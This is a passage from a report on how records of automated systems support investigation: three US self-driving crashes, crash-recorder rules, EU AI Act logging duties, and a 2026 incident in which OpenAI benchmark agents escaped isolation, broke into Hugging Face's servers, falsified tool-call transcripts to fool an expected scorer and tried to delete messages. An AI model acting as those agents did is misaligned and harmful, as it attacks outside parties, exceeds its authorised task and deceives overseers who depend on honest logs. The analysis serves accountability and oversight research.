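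For such decisions, a clinic or law firm can still limit what the agent may do without a person. A clinic might let the agent order another blood test but not cancel a treatment, and a law firm might let it draft a settlement but not sign it. The person who makes the final decision takes the monitor's place. To be able to disagree with the agent, that person needs enough time and access to the original scan or case file.

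## Records of automated vehicle crashes

If a harmful command gets past every check, investigators depend on what the machine recorded. Three American car crashes suggest this record supports trust only if it covers the system's decision, survives the crash and is available to someone other than the operator. Uber recorded a 2018 crash in detail and gave investigators the data. Cruise had an excellent record of a 2023 crash but didn't make sure that regulators saw all of it. After a 2019 crash, Tesla told the victims' lawyers it didn't have a certain record, but later found it on its own servers.

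### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timeline below. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

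| Seconds before impact | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | The operator looks down | Cabin camera |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Driving log |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her. Class: "other". Predicted path: stationary | Driving log |
| 4.2 | Class: vehicle. Predicted path: stationary | Driving log |
| 3.9 | Class: vehicle. Predicted path: along the next lane | Driving log |
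| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Driving log |
| 2.6 | Class: bicycle. Predicted path: stationary | Driving log |
| 2.5 | Class: bicycle. Predicted path: along the next lane | Driving log |
| 1.5 | Class: "other", partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her | Driving log |
| 1.2 | Class: bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins | Driving log |
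| about 1 | The operator looks up | Cabin camera |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Driving log |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph | Driving log |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It based its predictions on an object's class and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

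Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, a problem that braking monitors also face. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or applying the brakes very abruptly. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

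The log is detailed enough for an outsider to estimate what this design cost. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have covered 3.9 metres first, leaving 18.4 metres for braking. It would then have hit her at

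√(19.3² − 2 × 9 × 18.4) ≈ 6.4 m/s

or about 14 mph instead of 39. Volvo ran its own simulation of the factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Assuming ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The driving log recorded no sensor or system failure. As far as the log shows, the software worked as Uber had designed it, so it would have passed a check against that design. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

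The driving log could not show why the operator reacted so late, so investigators needed other evidence. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The cabin video showed her looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads.

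A genuine recording was also misleading. The woman becomes visible in the forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found that visibility was much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a person in similar clothes from 637 feet away.

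The Volvo's control modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the crash. Investigators compared this data with Uber's and found that the two agreed on how the car had moved. The modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber alone. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied the data summary and a playback, and its chief of staff was one of three members of the group that investigated the automation. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and it is unlikely to have forged a log that damaged its own position. But if the log had shown that Uber was not at fault, outsiders would have had little way to check it.

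Uber also made little use of its records before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who reviewed cabin videos caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, although she had driven the route 73 times.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped for a moment, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

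The car's data was good enough for engineers to explain that last decision. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with a California regulator that includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent traced the dragging to these steps:

1. The software tracked the woman correctly until the first car hit her, but then lost reliable track of her as she was thrown through the air.
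2. Just before the Cruise car hit her, the lidar sensors that the collision detection relied on had only her raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car and concluded that the impact was from the side.
3. The design called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but for pulling over after a side impact.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. Because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept this as a place to stop.
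5. The car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph. Dragging her made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault, and the car stopped for good 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

Exponent thought that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, but that an attentive one would have stopped to find out what had happened.

The rest of the filing is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what Cruise told other people. An engineer described the dragging in a company-wide chat at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and more than 100 employees had been told about it before that day's meetings with officials. What people outside the company received varied:

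| Audience | What Cruise showed or said |
|---|---|
| Police, on the night | A 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| Journalists | A slowed-down version that stops just before the Cruise car hits the woman |
| City police, fire and transport officials, 3 October | The full 45-second video and, according to Cruise employees, a discussion of the dragging |
| The mayor's office, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | The full video, or an attempt to play it over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging |
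| NHTSA, hours after its meeting | A copy of the full video |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and then answer any questions. The DMV later complained that it had seen only part of the crash and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, had hired the firm, which didn't interview the regulators.

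Quinn Emanuel also could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. Cruise had recorded the crash from nine camera angles but had no reliable record of what it had shown to whom. Fortune (2024) adds that the investigation could not determine exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

If the car had automatically sent regulators the length and hash of its full recording, they would have known that a 14-second clip was incomplete, and they could later have checked that the 45-second file was the original. They would still have needed someone to tell them what to look for, because the dragging is visible in only one of the nine camera views.

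The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. The following year Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with federal prosecutors and admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

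### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

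The car combined its record of what its cameras and software had detected with other data, such as messages between its components, in a single file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle site, reports that the car uploaded the file to Tesla within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

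*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes what happened to the two copies. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a memory stick and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on risked starting an automatic update that would overwrite the deleted file.

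For years Tesla told the lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker helping the lawyers objected that this could destroy the evidence. The two sides agreed that he could work from an exact copy of the memory instead. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

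Tesla then said the snapshot had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its Autopilot managers, who thought someone had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that the data helped Tesla's case, so the company had no reason to hide it. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

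Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. It showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had still planned a path straight through the vehicle. At 62 mph, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The data could not establish how much responsibility belonged to the driver. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

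In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a large influence on the verdict. Tesla called that dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial.

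Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, still listed the case as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early October.

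The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't recover the data from a similar crash today. Stronger security protects the data from tampering by outsiders, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the manufacturer for access to it.

### What crash recorders must capture

An *event data recorder*, or EDR, is a small memory, usually in the airbag computer, that stores a few seconds of data around a crash. American law doesn't require EDRs, but it sets minimum standards for carmakers that install them. The long-standing standard covers the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second of data such as speed and the use of the accelerator and brakes. In December 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second and gave carmakers several years to comply. The European Union has required EDRs in all new cars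 since July 2024.

A recorder like this may miss a collision with a pedestrian. The usual trigger is a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag going off. In Tempe, the car's speed fell by only about 3 km/h in the first 0.7 seconds after impact, and the airbags did not go off. European rules add a trigger for cars with special pedestrian protection, such as a bonnet that pops up.

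UN Regulation 157 requires a different kind of record. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver having to watch the road all the time, and its main aim is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. Such cars need a *data storage system for automated driving*, or DSSAD. This makes an entry when, for example:

- the system switches on or off
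- it asks the driver to take over, or the driver overrides it
- it starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre
- it begins to bring the car to a safe stop because the driver hasn't responded
- it detects a collision or a serious fault

Each entry contains the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, the reason. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running. The data must be protected against tampering and remain readable after a severe crash, even without the car's main power supply.

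Compared with Uber's log, both records leave out much of what explained the Tempe crash:

| Fact about the crash | EDR | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking before impact | Yes, if triggered | No |
| Whether the system was driving | Sometimes | Yes |
| Software version | No | Yes |
| What the sensors detected | No | No |
| The woman's changing classification | No | No |
| Her predicted path | No | No |
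| Why the car delayed braking | No | No |
| Where the operator was looking | No | No |

A DSSAD's clock is also too coarse to show the delay in such a crash. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay took up one second of that time. Each DSSAD entry is accurate only to within a second.

The UN's newer rules cover automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle regulation forum for a vote that June. The draft adds duties for manufacturers, which would have to run an audited safety management system, present a *safety case* (a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe), monitor their cars on the road, and report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports would help regulators learn of crashes they might otherwise miss, but regulators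 would still get most of their information from the manufacturer, as NHTSA did from Cruise.

A car's owner can hire an expert to read an ordinary EDR without asking the manufacturer. American rules require carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, and federal law treats the data as the owner's property. The detailed files that explain a decision, like Tesla's snapshot, usually lack these protections.

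A car could send a hash of the file to an outsider as soon as it uploads the file to the manufacturer. In the Tesla case, the hash would have shown within minutes that the snapshot existed. A hash can't restore a file that someone later deletes, so the car should also keep its own copy until the owner or the police release it. It could send a second copy to an insurer in case the car is destroyed. The files show where people drive and whom the cameras filmed, so the car would have to encrypt that second copy, and the owner or a court could hold the key.

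## Records of the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents

After each of these crashes, investigators knew which company had built the car. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, caught an AI agent system breaking into its servers but couldn't tell whose it was. The system belonged to OpenAI, which realised this only a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they got around both restrictions.

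### From the attack to its source

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a message board |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 | Agents read data from Hugging Face's production servers, then run commands on them |
| 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
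| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's internal systems leads its staff to the ExploitGym agents |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face had good records of what happened on its own servers. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

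The two companies found the connection by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. As with the mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example, the operator needed a record from outside its control to understand its own records.

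### What the investigators saw

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers' joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

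OpenAI set the period the three reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The reviewers state that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved.

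They worked mainly from two records:

- A copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators pieced together about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.
- About 1,300 transcripts each contained the reasoning and actions of a single agent.

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the selection was complete, they took random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

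In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for the board's address. The investigators already had some of them. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and found a likely author for six more. One untraced message in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages whose authors are missing from the set. That just about supports the investigators' estimate that agents in the new set wrote well over 95% of the messages.

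The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, as were the ledger and the harness's log in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The test also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some transcripts.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so the copy would not include any messages deleted before then. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and think it unlikely that any succeeded. Agents also exchanged some files and messages outside the board.

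Most of the transcripts had small gaps, and some ended early. They also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them, but couldn't identify it from the records.

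### How they arrived at 700

The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board presumably comes from the text search, which matched 1,196 transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that read all the transcripts. It flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something that clearly helped, such as looking for exposed credentials, so an agent could count as an attacker without touching Hugging Face's servers.

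GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but aren't confident that they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

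People could have checked the count by reading a random sample of 100 of the 1,200 transcripts. If they had classified those correctly, they would have known the number of attackers to within about 120. But many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so even that would have been hard in six days.

### Falsified transcripts

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check transcripts for cheating, but the agents believed its scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted those answers. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

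Some of the agents learned to falsify tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

Telling agents that someone will check their records gives a cheating agent a reason to tamper with them, so the records must be kept out of its reach. As in Dai and colleagues' experiments, a hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, but a log of the programs that ran could have, if it had been kept outside the agent's machine.

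OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Both accounts could be true if those systems use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference.

The accounts also differ on smaller points. In both reports, an agent finds Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues mention two. According to Dubach, a blogger who compared the published accounts, Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of an outside server to 04:01 on 9 July. The first such access that OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34. The companies may be describing different events, or one company may lack a record of the earlier access.

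Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also revised its description of the incident, later reporting that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such corrections are harmless if they are dated, because readers can then see what a company knew and when.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers out of reach would do little to prevent such attacks.

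Wijk and colleagues base their view largely on the reasoning that the agents wrote down before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and consider the two motives hard to separate, so the evidence for their view is weaker than it would seem from the count of 97 alone.

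They also concluded that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part, but such concerns rarely stopped an agent. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

Written reasoning is evidence of why an agent acted, but it doesn't show the cause directly. A model produces it in the same way as the rest of its output, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that it may not match what caused the action. It is more convincing when it explains behaviour that would otherwise make no sense. These agents wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts, then spent days on something that was a problem only if they believed this. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments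 for the others, which fits their stated wish to help.

The agents may also have been fairly candid in their reasoning because they didn't expect anyone to read it. They tried hard to falsify the records of their actions but showed little interest in changing their reasoning, and one wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Agents that expect their reasoning to be read may write it differently. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring them.

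An agent's actions alone can support some conclusions about its intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. That seems a fair reading of cautious behaviour, but Hugging Face's server logs couldn't show that the agents had a false belief about a scorer at another company.

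### How long discovery took

Two other cases from 2026 took much longer to become public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations during the company's evaluations, starting in April.

| Incident | First access | When the developer knew | Disclosure | Time from access to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
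| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | By 30 July | Public told on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The Hugging Face case was probably quicker because the victim noticed the attack, kept detailed records and published a warning within days. But OpenAI's investigation started from an alert about its own systems, not from that warning.

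OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access in the Medicare incident, and better monitoring might have shortened that delay. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. More detailed logs would not necessarily have shortened this second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access and provided more data when they asked. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from doing the same. An auditor with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

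### What better records would have settled

The claim about the model was the hardest of the four for Hugging Face to check, because the company could see the commands but not which model had produced them. An agent that breaks into a server has no reason to present its attestation there, although supporters of TRACE cite the incident. OpenAI would have benefited more from a complete log of its agents' outgoing connections. Its staff could have searched such a log on 17 July for contacts with Hugging Face, although some of the traffic went through outside servers first.

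Better records might also have shown where instructions came from. Agents on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing their messages, and 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. A valid signature would have shown which agent sent an instruction, but not whether a person had authorised it.

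Hugging Face's own logs were better evidence of what happened on its servers than the agents' transcripts, which could contain false results. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had run code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The task instructions limited agents to one flaw in one target program, so attacking Hugging Face was clearly forbidden, but there was no check to stop a forbidden command before it ran. OpenAI later tried the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the transcripts, and in preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an attack it already knew about.

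Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

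On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaw and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

OpenAI now has software that monitors its agents' reasoning, and believes this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff also received the alert in June and let the run continue. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

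## Legal duties to record, audit and supervise

OpenAI decided which of its records the outside investigators could see. A law can take that decision away from the operator, or go further and bar a system from use until outsiders can check it. Most current and forthcoming rules somewhat limit the operator's control over records but do little to keep systems that outsiders can't check out of use. They require records, tests or a responsible person, but rarely evidence that would let an outsider verify a single decision without trusting the operator.

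### What the EU AI Act requires before a sale

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that puts a system on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

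Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to meet these requirements, among others:

- The system can automatically record events over its lifetime (Article 12).
- People can oversee it while it runs, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it (Article 14).
- It is accurate enough for its purpose, copes with errors and resists outsiders who try to alter its output (Article 15). The instructions must state how accurate it is.
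- It has passed a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements (Article 43).

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

For most uses in Annex III, including the ranking of emergency calls, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only some biometric systems on that list need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Medical device law already requires a notified body's approval for an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, and under the AI Act that body would also examine the pump's logging and human oversight.

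None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

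The Omnibus did not change the wording of the logging duty but may narrow its scope. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit specific requirements, including logging, for products whose own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify the products and requirements. The Commission could therefore reduce the pump's logging duty before it takes effect.

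### Whether anyone must be able to detect tampering

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The text doesn't require companies to prove that nobody altered their logs, although Containment AI's *EU AI Act Art. 12* (2026), a vendor's article, claims that it does. The text also doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or copies held by an outsider.

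Article 15 comes closer, because someone who can rewrite a log may be exploiting a weakness that the provider should have fixed. But it covers unauthorised third parties, and an operator that edits its own log is not one.

The Omnibus also lets many systems satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. That law requires products to protect stored data only from manipulation the user has not authorised, so it offers little protection when the user is the organisation under investigation.

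Standards could add what the Act leaves out. They are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards on logging, one international and one European, were still drafts in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international one supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the Act.

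The 2025 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, published by the European standards body CEN as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can include". The organisation must identify what protection its logs need, but the draft's general requirements don't prescribe a method. The draft defines an independent audit but doesn't make one a condition of using the system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains that an organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete stored logs. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can keep the data secure.

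The European draft is more demanding in one way. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Checking the version is close to checking that the stated model produced the output, but an authority that reads a version number in a log still has to trust whoever wrote it there.

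The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. A provider could therefore have its system record that a pump failed to confirm a command, which would reveal some gaps that don't show in an ordinary log. Where harm is irreversible, logs must last long enough for someone to identify the harm and work out its cause. The draft includes a clause on protecting logs, but the text may still change. CEN plans to publish the standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

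### A misranked emergency call

Suppose the Act's duties already apply, and a woman calls an ambulance at 02:14 because her husband is sweating and has jaw pain. Software transcribes the call and gives it the lowest of four priorities. A dispatcher accepts the ranking, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and the man dies of a heart attack.

The Act sets out specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For emergency calls, the provider decides which events are relevant to risk. A sensible log of a call would include the time, the software version, the transcript, the priority and any change by the dispatcher.

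Even with such a log, an investigator would need other evidence for much of what happened:

| Question | What a sensible log shows | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software receive what the woman said? | The transcript | The original recording, ideally with a hash held elsewhere |
| Did the approved version rank the call? | A version number | An attestation, or a rerun of the committed model |
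| Did the dispatcher really consider the ranking? | A click on "accept" | The screen display, the time spent on it and the dispatcher's account |
| When did the ambulance leave? | The time of the order | The ambulance's own location record |
| Is any call missing? | Nothing | The phone company's list of calls |

The dispatcher's part may be the hardest to reconstruct. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for work that people and AI share. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carries out. If the dispatcher had eight seconds per call and the software was usually right, a click on "accept" is weak evidence that anyone supervised the decision. In August, the German standards institute issued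 a draft standard on human oversight (DIN, 2026), which may make the duty to supervise more concrete.

The provider and the dispatch centre can read whatever logs they hold. If the provider establishes that its software probably contributed to the death, it must report this to the national authority within ten days of learning of the incident. Before reporting, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The authority can demand the logs and the technical documentation, and the source code if those are not enough.

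Under the Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on most Annex III systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, but the widow has no right to the logs. She may be able to get them by suing. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't produce it, the court presumes that the product was defective, which gives providers a reason to keep good records.

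The Act requires a system to be able to keep records before it can be sold, but does not require its decisions to be verifiable. Even if a system complied with every article above, the investigator might still have to trust the provider about which version ran and the dispatch centre about which calls it received.

### Evidence about how aircraft software was built

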